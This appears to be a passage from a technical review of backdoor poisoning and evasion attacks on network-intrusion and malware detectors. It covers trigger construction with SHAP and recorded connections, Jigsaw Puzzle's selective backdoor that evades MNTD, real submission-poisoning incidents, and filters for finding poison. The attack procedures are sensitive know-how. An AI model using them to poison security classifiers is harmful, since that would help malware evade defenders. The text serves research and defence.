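Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe an attack that fails the last condition. It altered the times between packets so that a detector would accept malicious traffic, and it worked while the altered values stayed in the computer's memory. When the researchers saved the traffic as a capture file and read it back, the detector's error returned almost to its original level, and the attack lost most of its effect. The file format had partly undone the changes because it stores times in whole microseconds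 and requires timestamps to move forward. This happened without the traffic crossing a network. A second detector, built to look for tampering with the timing, still flagged 98.6% of the altered samples after they had gone through the file.

Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects place on the features. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change in the features exactly. An attacker can do this with a digital image, where each pixel can be set separately, but not with a traffic summary. An attacker who can control only some features exactly can limit the search to those.

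An attacker can also try changes to the traffic itself and observe how they affect the features. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an evasion attack by Tan and colleagues that does this while sending the traffic. One program predicts the feature values of the unfinished flow, and another chooses the next change from a fixed set of permitted changes. The attack evaded most of the classifiers they tested at least 64.2% of the time.

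### How often edited rows are impossible

Sheatsley and colleagues measured how often attacks that ignore these limits produce impossible rows. To do this, they learned from data the rules that valid rows satisfy. Their method starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that a real row violates. One example uses two features, the protocol (TCP or UDP) and whether a TCP flag is set. Real data contains TCP flows with and without the flag, and UDP flows without it. Those three cases eliminate every candidate rule except "the protocol is TCP or the flag is not set".

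On network intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of the examples produced by standard evasion attacks broke the learned rules. Forcing the examples to obey the rules raised the attacked model's accuracy by up to 34%. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly found that up to 80.3% of examples were invalid, depending on the attack.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that changing fewer features does not make a row more realistic. The edited five-packet row was impossible even though only its mean had changed.

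Rules make an attack harder but don't prevent it. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) presents two evasion methods that obey such rules and still made models misclassify more than 95% of inputs. Even an attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time. But a row that obeys every learned rule may still match no traffic that the attacker can send, because the rules describe relations between features, not whether a server would reply or a firewall would let the packets through.

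All of these figures come from evasion attacks. In poisoning, a row of feature values that no real traffic could produce can still corrupt the model if the attacker can write it into the training set. An attacker who can only send traffic has to choose feasible values from the start.

### A backdoor built from recorded connections

To avoid reversing the feature extractor, Severi and colleagues searched recorded traffic for an example whose features were already close to the values they wanted. They then reused the connections that produced those features.

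The main experiment used the Neris botnet in CTU-13. The detector works from Zeek's connection log. For each internal machine and destination port, the extractor combines all connections in a time window, such as 30 seconds, into one row. The row contains the number of connections by protocol and by how they ended, and the number of different outside addresses. It also contains the sum, minimum and maximum of the packets, bytes and durations.

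#### The five steps

1. The attacker ranks the features by how well they separate malicious rows from benign ones.
2. For the highest-ranked features, the attacker chooses target values that are high but still occur in real data. Severi and colleagues used the 95th percentile, the value that 5% of rows exceed.
3. The attacker looks for a real row close to these targets. This step is necessary because the targets were chosen one feature at a time, and no single row may have them all.
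4. The attacker goes back to the connection log and finds the connections that the extractor combined into that row. These connections are the trigger.
5. A machine that the attacker controls makes the same pattern of connections alongside benign traffic, and the defender's monitoring collects the result. Later, the attacker makes the same connections alongside malicious traffic.

In the fourth step, the attacker looks up connections in the log that produced the desired values, instead of calculating which connections would produce them. The combined row will not match the example exactly, because the benign traffic adds its own bytes and connections. But those additions can only raise totals and maximums, so a high target is easier to meet than a precise one.

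#### What the attacker needs

This is a clean-label attack, so the attacker does not need to control the labels. The trigger goes only into benign traffic.

Nor does the attacker need to see inside the model. Severi and colleagues ranked features in two ways. One, called SHAP, estimates each feature's contribution by querying the victim's model many times. The other trains a separate decision tree on the attacker's own data and checks which features it relies on. Such a tree prefers questions that reduce uncertainty, which one version of the method measures as entropy. If a share *p* of the rows is malicious, the entropy in bits is:

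H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A group that is half malicious has an entropy of 1 bit. A question that splits it into two equal groups, one 90% malicious and the other 10%, reduces the average entropy to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. Features with the largest gains rank highest. This method worked well enough that the attacker did not need to query the victim's model.

The attacker still needs a small dataset that resembles the victim's training data, and at least one machine on the monitored network. A follow-up paper on defences, *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), adds that the attacker must know which features the detector uses. That makes the attack grey-box in NIST's terms.

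#### How well it worked

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on a neural network and a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. They measured success only on test rows that a clean model classified correctly. The attack had notable success against both models when 0.1% to 0.5% of the training set was poisoned.

The 2024 follow-up repeated the attack on gradient boosting with the same botnet and averaged the results for two ways of ranking features, with five runs each:

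| Share of training rows poisoned | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% |
| 1% | 88.5% |
| 2% | 85.8% |
| 5% | 79.9% |

The attack achieved most of its gain with 0.5% poison, and ten times as much did not improve the result. Spelter and colleagues needed a far smaller share of poisoned rows, reaching 100% for one type of attack with 0.005%, but they also controlled the labels and used a different model and dataset.

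In a training set of a million rows, a poisoning rate of 0.1% means 1,000 rows. If each row covers 30 seconds of one machine's traffic to one port, a single machine using one port would have to repeat the pattern for a little over eight hours. At 1%, it would take about three and a half days. Using several ports or machines at once would shorten this.

#### Making the traffic less conspicuous

Some of the connections behind a real row, such as those to other ports, are unrelated to the chosen features. Severi and colleagues therefore also tested a reduced trigger, the shortest unbroken run of connections that still gives the target values. It was somewhat less successful on average, and its rows could still stand out from ordinary traffic.

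Their third version generates new connections with a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. Here the variables are fields of the connection log: the service, protocol, port and closing state, and the packets and bytes in each direction. Each field depends directly on only a few others, its parents, so the probability of a whole log entry is a product of simpler ones:

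P(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × P(v₂ | parents of v₂) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

The attacker estimates from benign traffic how the values of different fields depend on one another, fixes the fields that determine the chosen features, and draws the rest at random given the fixed ones. If 80% of benign connections with a certain service and protocol close normally, so will about 80% of the generated connections with that service and protocol. Drawing each field independently would produce strange combinations, such as a short address lookup with thousands of packets.

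To measure how well this hid the poison, Severi and colleagues first ran an anomaly detector called an isolation forest on the feature vectors. It splits the data at random and treats rows that end up alone after few splits as anomalies. It was ineffective at finding the poisoned rows. They then compared clean and poisoned data in the problem space, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M, this is:

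d = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if 90% of clean connections and 80% of poisoned ones use TCP, and the rest use UDP, the distance is 0.12. The generated triggers were close to the original traffic by this measure. A small distance means the poison is hard to recognise from its overall statistics, but an analyst who looks at one machine over time may still notice a recurring pattern.

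The generated trigger remained effective at different poisoning rates, but in the follow-up, Severi and colleagues note that it often caused even an unpoisoned neural network to misclassify. Its success rate against a neural network therefore partly measures evasion, even though that rate excludes rows that a clean model misses without the trigger.

#### Limits of the method

The Bayesian network models the fields within one connection but not the relationships between connections. For example, a computer usually looks up a website's address before connecting to it, so a generated web connection without a preceding lookup could look odd.

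The Bayesian network generates log entries rather than packets, so some of the traffic it describes may also be impossible under TCP. An entry can combine values that are each common but cannot occur together. To produce an entry for a normally completed connection, the attacker needs a server that will reply with the right number of packets and bytes.

The trigger recovered directly from recorded traffic is more likely to be achievable in real traffic, because those connections did take place once. The attacker still has to reproduce them from a different machine, perhaps with different servers, and fit them into the same time window. If a window boundary falls in the middle of the pattern, the extractor splits it between two rows, and both may fall short of the target values.

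### What a feature-space result proves

A successful feature-space attack shows that a model can learn the wrong association if poisoned rows enter its training data. An attacker who can write to the training set can insert those rows directly, but still needs traffic that carries the trigger past the detector afterwards. An attacker who can only send traffic also needs traffic that produces the poisoned rows. The feature-space result doesn't show that either kind of traffic can be generated.

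*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* concludes from the framework of Pierazzi and colleagues that feature-space success rates systematically overestimate how often a real attack would succeed. This happens because a real attacker has fewer changes to choose from. If the best change in feature space is not among them, the attacker has to use one that moves the model's score less.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, show how much an attack's success can depend on what the attacker is free to change. They studied two pretrained models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which take a set of labelled rows as input for each prediction instead of training on them. The researchers set chosen features in ten of 2,000 rows to values far outside the normal range and labelled those rows benign. On data from CIC-IDS2017, this backdoor succeeded 96% of the time on one model and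 99.7% on the other. A weaker attacker could only choose which real, correctly labelled rows the models received, and favoured those closest to the opposite class. Accuracy did not systematically fall even when this attacker chose a fifth of the rows. The two attackers also differed in their aims and their control of the labels, so the gap does not reflect realism alone. The study also tested only one way of selecting rows. The backdoor of Severi and colleagues gives the attacker an intermediate degree of freedom, since it uses real connections and correct labels but new combinations of traffic.

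Feature-space measurements, such as the number of features an attacker must change, can also make a detector look safer than it is, because one change to a real program can alter many features. Pierazzi and colleagues tested Sec-SVM, an Android malware detector designed so that an attacker has to change many features to evade it. They copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that prevented the added code from running. Each piece of code changed several features, so having to change more of them was little obstacle. Every malicious app that their software could modify without an error evaded the detector, and modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

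According to *CaFA* (2025), no general method can turn feature-space attacks into real ones across different fields, so researchers have to solve the problem separately for network traffic, documents and programs. Many stop before producing a real attack. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) lists existing tools that could replay its altered flows on a network, but leaves the replay to future work.

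## Poisoning malware detectors

Files are easier for an attacker to control than network traffic. To poison a traffic detector from outside, an attacker has to send a trigger across a network that adds delays, and rely on other machines to reply. To poison a malware detector, the attacker can build a program offline and run a copy of the feature extractor on it. A static extractor always computes the same features from the same file, so the attacker knows in advance which values the victim will get. The file then arrives intact and becomes a single training example.

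It is hard to add a trigger to a program without breaking it. A program usually still runs if someone changes the date in its header, adds an unused section or appends data to the end, but removing a function that it imports can stop it from starting. Many features therefore can't be changed safely, and the attacker has to build the trigger from the rest.

Getting the file into a training set can be as simple as uploading it. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain why security companies depend on outside files. A good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and benign software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs and many versions of popular ones. Companies therefore acquire labelled files from public scanning services such as VirusTotal. Vetting so many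 files takes specialised staff and tools.

An attacker who cannot control the labels that the antivirus products assign can still mount a clean-label attack. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them, and the products correctly label them benign. The attacker later builds the same trigger into malware.

### Choosing a trigger with SHAP

The trigger in this attack is a group of features, each with a chosen value. The Windows detectors that Severi and colleagues attacked use 2,351 features, most of which have little influence on the result. To find the influential ones, the researchers used SHAP, which explains a model's prediction for a file by dividing the score among the features. Each feature gets a positive or negative share.

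The shares are based on the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. A feature's share is the average change in the score when that feature is added, over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a file scores 0 without features A and B, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 5 with both. Adding A raises the score by 2 if A comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so A's share is 3. Adding B raises it by 1 or 3, so B's share is 2. The shares add up to the full score of 5. With thousands of features there are far too many orders to try, so SHAP software uses shortcuts and approximations.

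In a malware detector, a feature with a positive share pushes the model towards "malicious", and one with a negative share pushes it towards "benign". An attacker can add up the absolute values of a feature's shares over many files to measure how much the feature matters in either direction, or add up the signed values to see which class it favours overall.

Severi and colleagues built two kinds of trigger from these totals. For an independent trigger, the attacker takes the features with the largest absolute totals and chooses each one's value separately. The attacker can choose a value that few files have, so that few clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, or a fairly common value that the model does not associate strongly with either class.

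For a combined trigger, the attacker looks for values that already occur together in benign software:

1. Choose the feature that pushes the model most strongly towards "benign".
2. For that feature, choose a value that is common and also favours "benign".
3. Set aside every file that does not have this value.
4. Repeat with the remaining files until the trigger has enough features.

The third step ensures that real files with the whole combination exist, which choosing each value independently does not. If each chosen value occurs in 5% of 600,000 files and the features are unrelated, about 75 files have a given three of the values, about four files have a given four, and probably none has a given five. Severi and colleagues similarly found that independent triggers matched no existing file after three or four features, while hundreds or thousands of files still matched combined triggers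 of up to 32 features.

### Results on feature vectors

The first experiments edited feature vectors with no limit on which features could change. They used the original EMBER dataset, which has 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious. The targets were a gradient boosting model and a four-layer neural network. The success rate covers only malware that a clean model detects.

The table gives the success rate against the gradient boosting model when 1% of the training set, or 6,000 benign files, carried the trigger.

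| Features in trigger | Independent, rare values | Independent, weakly aligned values | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% | 59.7% | 45.7% |
| 8 | 85.1% | 97.2% | 76.3% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

A longer trigger could reduce the number of poisoned files needed. With 16 weakly aligned features, 1,500 poisoned files, or 0.25%, were enough for a success rate of 97.5%. Accuracy on clean files hardly changed.

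The neural network was more resistant. A combined trigger needed 32 features to reach 95% success at the same 1% poisoning rate, and 128 to reach 99%. Raising the rate did not always help the attack. With 16 weakly aligned features, success fell from 79% at a 0.5% rate to 63% at 1% and 46% at 2%, for reasons that are unclear.

Independent triggers were also easier to notice in attacks on the network, because a clean network often classified almost all benign files with such a trigger as malicious. A company that ran its current detector on new files before training would notice a cluster of files with benign antivirus labels that the detector classified as malicious. Combined triggers changed the clean network's accuracy on benign files by only about 0.3 percentage points.

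The attack worked without access to the victim's model. When Severi and colleagues computed a 16-feature trigger on the neural network and used it against the gradient boosting model, poisoning 1% of the training data reduced accuracy on malware with the trigger by about 82 percentage points. An attacker with access to a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with access to all of it.

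### Results on files that still work

To apply a trigger to real programs, Severi and colleagues had to exclude most of EMBER's 2,351 features. EMBER computes 2,316 of them by hashing, which assigns items such as text strings to a fixed number of buckets and counts the items in each. An attacker cannot easily find strings that would produce a desired count. Some of the remaining 35 features depend on one another. For example, adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections. After removing such overlaps, the researchers had 17 features that their software could set independently.

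The paper describes the attack with these 17 features as only slightly weaker, but some of its figures show a large drop. In the runs used to test defences, the success rate against the gradient boosting model at 1% poison was 41% with rare values, 44% with weakly aligned values and 17% with a combined trigger. An unrestricted trigger of 16 features had succeeded almost every time. At 2% poison, the restricted attack was roughly as strong as the unrestricted one at 1%. The weakest attacker tested could use only the 17 features, a substitute model and a fifth of the data. This attacker lowered accuracy on malware with the trigger by about 11 percentage points at 1% poison and about 40 at 4%.

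To test whether the altered programs still work, Severi and colleagues applied one trigger designed for each model to 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, then ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. For the gradient boosting trigger, their software could alter 75 of the benign programs, and all 75 still behaved as benign. The triggers did not change the verdict of either of two commercial antivirus products on any benign program. This supports the clean-label assumption, at least for those products.

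Malware was more fragile, and only 61% to 66% of the malicious programs that the software could alter still showed malicious behaviour, which left at most 47 of the original 100. The alteration did not cause all of that loss, because the sandbox had classified seven of the 100 as benign before the change. When the software failed to apply the trigger, the program was usually already larger than the file size that the trigger required.

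An attacker can work around some of these losses. Poisoning needs only a small number of benign files, so the attacker can discard any that fail. Malware authors also have the source code of their own programs and can write them to fit the trigger. The losses compound for an attacker who wants to hide malware written by others. If 47% of programs still work after the change and the backdoor hides 44% of those, only about one in five both works and evades the detector.

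Severi and colleagues also tested two other file types. For PDFs, they used 10,000 files with 135 features each and a random forest as the detector. They applied the trigger to each document with an existing editing tool, then extracted the features again to include any side effects of the edits. Faults in the tool limited the trigger to 30 features and the poison to documents that the tool had altered correctly. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the backdoor succeeded 79% of the time on average, although results varied widely at lower rates.

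For Android, the researchers used the Drebin dataset of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps. It has more than 545,000 features, each recording whether an app has a certain property. The trigger could only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists the permissions and hardware an app requests. Each addition changes a single line and should not affect how the app runs. The researchers relied on this restriction to keep the apps working and did not run a sandbox test like the one for Windows. With a 30-feature trigger and a 2% poisoning rate, the backdoor succeeded 57% of the time against a linear SVM.

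| Data | What the attacker could change | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Any 16 features | 1% | 100% |
| Windows | 17 features that software can set in real programs | 1% | 44% |
| PDF | 30 features, applied to real documents | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android | 30 manifest entries, additions only | 2% | 57% |

The Windows rows use a gradient boosting model and the weakly aligned values, while the PDF and Android rows use other models and combined triggers, so the table does not show which file type is easiest to poison. The near-perfect rates come from attacks in which the attacker can edit any feature.

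### A trigger that protects one family

Most attackers don't need a backdoor that can hide any malware. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's programs but their own. A backdoor that hides only one malware family should also be harder to find, because many detection methods look for a pattern that changes the model's output on almost any input.

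They began by testing the combined trigger of Severi and colleagues against MNTD, a detection method that trains thousands of small models with and without random backdoors, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups. MNTD reached an AUC of 0.919 on models that carried the combined trigger. The AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

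#### How the trigger becomes selective

Jigsaw Puzzle works on Android apps, and its trigger is a list of features to switch on. An algorithm searches for the list that minimises the sum of four terms:

- the model's error in classifying the attacker's own malware, with the trigger, as benign
- its error in classifying all other malware, with the trigger, as malicious
- its error in classifying benign apps, with the trigger, as benign
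- the size of the trigger.

Each term has a weight. In the main experiments, the first term counted five times as much as the second and third, because an attacker can tolerate protecting some other malware by accident. Trigger size had a small weight that discouraged long lists.

Evaluating these terms requires a poisoned model, which can't be trained without a trigger, so the algorithm alternates between improving the trigger and training the model. In each round, it improves the trigger against the current model, adds the new trigger to a small set of benign apps, and trains the model a little further on these apps and on clean data. *TrojanFlow* alternated in a similar way, but its attacker supplied the finished model to the victim. Here the attacker discards the model and submits only correctly labelled benign apps that contain the trigger.

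The victim's training data therefore contains no examples of other families' malware with the trigger, so the model can't learn from the poison to make an exception for them. The selectivity has to come from which features the algorithm chose. It could arise if other malware shows stronger evidence of being malicious. For example, if the attacker's malware typically scores 3 and other malware 6, a trigger that lowers the score by 4 hides only the attacker's. A neural network can also respond to particular combinations of features, so the trigger could cancel evidence that only the attacker's family shows.

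#### Results

Yang and colleagues used 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malicious apps from 400 families. Their detector was a neural network with one hidden layer and 10,000 input features. They poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps, treating each of ten families in turn as the attacker's own. The table shows five of these families, and its last two columns are for triggers that the attacker could build from real app code.

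| Family | Own malware hidden | Other malware hidden | Own, buildable trigger | Others, buildable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% | 93% | 13% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% | 79% | 4% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% | 92% | 42% |
| Cussul | 92% | 66% | not tested | not tested |
| Airpush | 74% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

The poisoned model performed the same as a clean one on apps without the trigger. Selectivity varied greatly between malware families. Cussul's trigger also hid two-thirds of all other malware, which the researchers traced to Cussul's similarity to other families. A simple statistical model made far larger errors separating Cussul from other malware than separating Mobisec. Airpush's trigger failed to hide some samples of Airpush itself. These usually had many malicious features, which a small trigger may not outweigh.

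A vendor may already have older samples of the attacker's malware. To test whether this would prevent the attack, Yang and colleagues put about two-thirds of a family's samples, correctly labelled as malicious, into the training data. The trigger still hid at least 88% of the malware in each of the three families they tried.

To make the trigger buildable, the researchers extended the evasion method of Pierazzi and colleagues, who copied working code from benign apps. For each feature, the software selected the code with the fewest side effects on other features, and every side effect counted as part of the trigger. The researchers found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Collecting it took 144 hours, but the attacker needs to do this only once. The buildable triggers contained 6, 31 and 53 features. An average app in the dataset has about 50 features, so adding the largest trigger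 roughly doubles that number, although some ordinary apps have around 200.

#### Why detection failed

MNTD had an AUC of 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor in an Android malware detector, but only 0.51 to 0.55 against Jigsaw Puzzle in the same detector, which is barely better than guessing. Telling the defender exactly which 2,171 features the attacker could use made no difference.

Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the backdoor's selectivity, but their results allow other explanations. Cussul's backdoor also escaped detection, although it hid most other malware and so was not very selective. The poisoning rate may also matter. It was 4% for the models in the first test, on Windows files, and between 0.1% and 0.2% for the Jigsaw Puzzle models. The ordinary Android backdoor also used the features most typical of benign apps, and the researchers gave MNTD that information. A fairer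 comparison would use an unselective trigger with the same poisoning rate and choice of features.

### How the trigger's values affect success and detection

Severi and colleagues had already noticed that the choice of values involves a trade-off. In their tests of 17-feature attacks, the isolation forest anomaly detector found all 6,000 poisoned files with independent triggers, but 204 with a combined trigger against the gradient boosting model.

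Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off directly in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* by keeping the trigger's features fixed and changing only their values. They used a fifth of the labelled training files in EMBER 2018, with 17 trigger features, and a fifth of the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, with 19. The detector was again a gradient boosting model, the poisoning rate was 1%, and they ran each experiment three times.

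They also compared choosing the benign files to poison at random with favouring those most similar to malware. The table gives the success rate for both methods, and the share of the poison that an isolation forest found when the files were malware-like. The names in the first column are the researchers' own.

| Dataset and values | ASR, random files | ASR, malware-like files | Poison found, malware-like files |
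|---|---|---|---|
| **EMBER 2018** | | | |
| Rare values (MinPopulation) | 77.7% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Co-occurring values (CombinedSHAP) | 46.9% | 86.9% | 0% |
| Weakly aligned, co-occurring (CorrCountAbsSHAP) | 28.8% | 79.3% | 1.1% |
| 95th percentile (Quantile95) | 45.6% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| **EMBER2024** | | | |
| Rare values (MinPopulation) | 15.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Co-occurring values (CombinedSHAP) | 7.2% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
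| Weakly aligned, co-occurring (CorrCountAbsSHAP) | 11.4% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| 95th percentile (Quantile95) | 9.7% | 92.7% | 29.1% |

The success rates are for models trained on all of the poison, before any filtering. Rare values had the highest success rates, but a defender who ran the isolation forest before training would remove every poisoned file. Values that occur together in real software had somewhat lower success rates, but the isolation forest missed almost all of the poison that used them. Two other filters gave broadly the same ranking, although they found less of the rare-value poison and more of some of the others.

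Choosing 95th-percentile values requires only the distribution of each feature, not SHAP scores for the values. This method still succeeded more than 90% of the time on both datasets with malware-like files. The botnet backdoor in the previous section also used 95th-percentile values.

Some of the results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points for the weakly aligned, co-occurring values on EMBER 2018 and 18 for the co-occurring values on EMBER2024. With three runs each, small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one works better than another.

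#### Why malware-like files work better

On EMBER2024, the choice of files mattered even more than the choice of values. Changing the files raised the figure for rare values from 15.7% to 99.1%. Utomo and colleagues suggest that malware-like files are closer to the decision boundary, so the model more easily connects the trigger with the benign class.

This is plausible because gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it. If the model already gives a benign file only a 1% probability of being malicious, the remaining error is 0.01, and using the trigger would reduce it by almost nothing. If the model gives the file a 60% probability, the error is 0.6, or 60 times as large, and using the trigger is an easy way to reduce it.

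Malware-like files may be harder to use in practice. The attack requires antivirus products to label them benign, and programs that resemble malware are the most likely to raise a false alarm. Under the rule Joyce and colleagues used for EMBER2024, a single alarm excludes a file from the benign class. An attacker could scan candidates first and submit only those that pass, but few might pass.

Utomo and colleagues limited the trigger to features that an attacker could plausibly change, but they worked only with feature vectors and modified no executable files. They therefore did not test whether malware still works with the trigger added, an important question given the fragile malware in Severi and colleagues' sandbox test. They do separate poisoning from evasion better than many other studies, because they count an attack as successful only if a clean model detects the malware with the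 trigger in place and the poisoned model does not.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Attackers have also fed misleading files to real security companies. In the reported cases, they made harmless files look malicious or added broken variants to a known malware family. Unlike the experiments, none of these attacks is known to have planted a backdoor.

#### Microsoft's false alarms in 2013

In the best-documented case, the victim was Microsoft, which reported the attack itself. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes how the company's antivirus system classified a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware on 7 March 2013. The false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

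Microsoft's investigation found that someone had sent the company hundreds of crafted files the day before. The files were clean but contained fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware. Microsoft's automated system learned to detect the crafted files, and the new detections also matched the real programs. In slides for the same talk, Batchelder and Jia (2013) list signs that the attacks they had seen were deliberate. The attackers had submitted files and usage data through Tor, a network that conceals the sender, and had changed crafted files in stages from clean to junk to malicious.

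Microsoft's account is strong evidence that outsiders can corrupt a detector through the files they submit, since the company had access to its own systems and little to gain from admitting the error. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because Microsoft describes an automated system that issued detections without saying that a trained classifier was at fault. The attack most resembles the "allergy attack" that made the Autograph signature generator produce signatures matching benign traffic.

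#### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, that it had secretly tricked rivals into classifying harmless files as malicious. They said this went on for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. According to them, Kaspersky's engineers inserted malicious code into copies of common programs and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would block the originals too. They said that one motive was anger at companies that copied Kaspersky's detections.

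Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party led it to misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Both former employees were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and Microsoft did not name a culprit.

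The evidence for the attacks is stronger than the evidence for the claim about who was behind them. A former technology chief of the antivirus company AVG told Reuters that the company had received waves of bad samples, usually four times a year, for about four years until early 2013. Avast, another antivirus company, found a large range of doctored network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected malware writers.

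No one disputes that Kaspersky publicised an experiment in 2010 with ten harmless files. VirusTotal showed that Kaspersky had flagged the files as malicious, and within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Reuters says that Kaspersky created the files, while KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, credits a German computer magazine.

KrebsOnSecurity also interviewed the head of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, about a similar test. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and about half of all the products did so a week later, although Dr.Web never flagged them. The head of Dr.Web considered the result proof that many companies followed the leaders. He also doubted that Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked its rivals.

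#### The VirusTotal case

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many samples within a short time, all with the same compilation time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that the uploader had used a tool that rewrites one program's code into many variants.

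Many of the variants did not run, but several antivirus vendors still classified them as members of the family. According to MITRE, the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family.

There is little evidence for that last step. The entry names no attacker, affected vendor or model, cites no published report, and gives no measurement of how any detector changed. The uploads and the vendors' verdicts are plausible, but it is unknown whether a model trained on the files became worse. The uploader may have had another aim, such as testing the rewriting tool. A second public database, AVID (2023), lists the case as "Ingest Poisoning", but its entry repeats the account in *ATLAS* and credits the same McAfee researchers, so it is not independent evidence.

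*ATLAS* now includes newer poisoning cases. One, from the security company Trend Micro, concerns an AI model hosted in a cloud container rather than a public feed of malware samples. The incidents described here in which outsiders misled malware detection all date from 2020 or earlier.

### Is misleading a labelling service label flipping?

The ten-file experiment comes close to label flipping. The files were harmless and nobody had altered them to look dangerous, but one company's false verdict spread to others. Although nobody reversed a correct label, a detector trained on those verdicts would receive the same data as if somebody had.

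In the Microsoft case, by contrast, the attacker changed only the contents of the files, and the company's own system then mislabeled these harmless files as malicious. This is the counterpart of packet-level poisoning. It is not a clean-label attack, because the resulting labels were false.

The labels on the VirusTotal variants are harder to judge. The variants came from real ransomware, so the family name correctly describes their origin. But a variant that cannot run cannot encrypt anyone's files, so "malicious" arguably misdescribes what it does.

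A record of who changed which label would expose an intruder in the labelling database. It would show nothing unusual if an attacker had instead caused the antivirus products to misclassify a file, because each verdict would have come from the proper source. To find that kind of error, a defender has to analyse the file again by a method that does not depend on the same products.

Counting votes from several products helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose five products each wrongly flag 1% of clean files. If their errors are unrelated, all five will flag the same clean file about once in ten billion clean files, but if four of them copy the fifth's verdicts, all five will flag one clean file in a hundred.

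If 14 companies flagged each of the ten harmless files, whether a dataset labelled them malicious would depend on its threshold. Yang and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least four products flagged it, and Joyce and colleagues required five without known business ties. Fourteen verdicts would meet both thresholds, unless too many of the 14 companies had such ties to meet the second. Excluding companies with ties would not remove every copied verdict, because a company can copy a rival's public verdict without a business tie. The original EMBER dataset required at least 40 products, so it would not have counted the files as malicious. A threshold that high also excludes real malware that fewer products recognise, including much new malware.

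Copying may be less common now. Reuters reported in 2015 that security companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on preventing false alarms. The waves of bad samples reaching AVG stopped after the company added filters for them and improved its detection software.

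## Finding poisoned data and repairing the model

A defender can search for poison in the training rows, their labels or the trained model's behaviour. Each search works only if the poison is unusual in a particular way. A defender can also make the stored data harder to corrupt.

### Unusual rows

Several of the studies above used an isolation forest to look for poisoned rows. This method splits the rows at random values of randomly chosen features and flags those that are isolated after few splits. Suppose a feature has values from 0 to 1 in 99 rows and the value 10 in one row. The first split on that feature has a 90% chance of falling between 1 and 10, which isolates the odd row immediately. A row in the middle of the 0 to 1 range takes many more splits to isolate.

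An isolation forest needs about as many splits to isolate poison with values common in benign data as to isolate any other row, so it missed most of the malware triggers made of values that occur together in real software. It can also miss rare values if the data has many other features. The 17-feature trigger for Windows malware covers 0.7% of the detector's 2,351 features, so a random split seldom uses one of them. In tests of that trigger on all the features, the isolation forest found only about 1% of the poisoned files. It found all the files with rare values when it used only the 32 most important features. The defender therefore has to guess which features the attacker would use.

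Spectral signatures, another filter, starts from the direction *v* in which the rows vary most. It scores each row *x* by its squared distance from the average row μ along that direction, and the defender discards the rows with the highest scores:

score = (v · (x − μ))²

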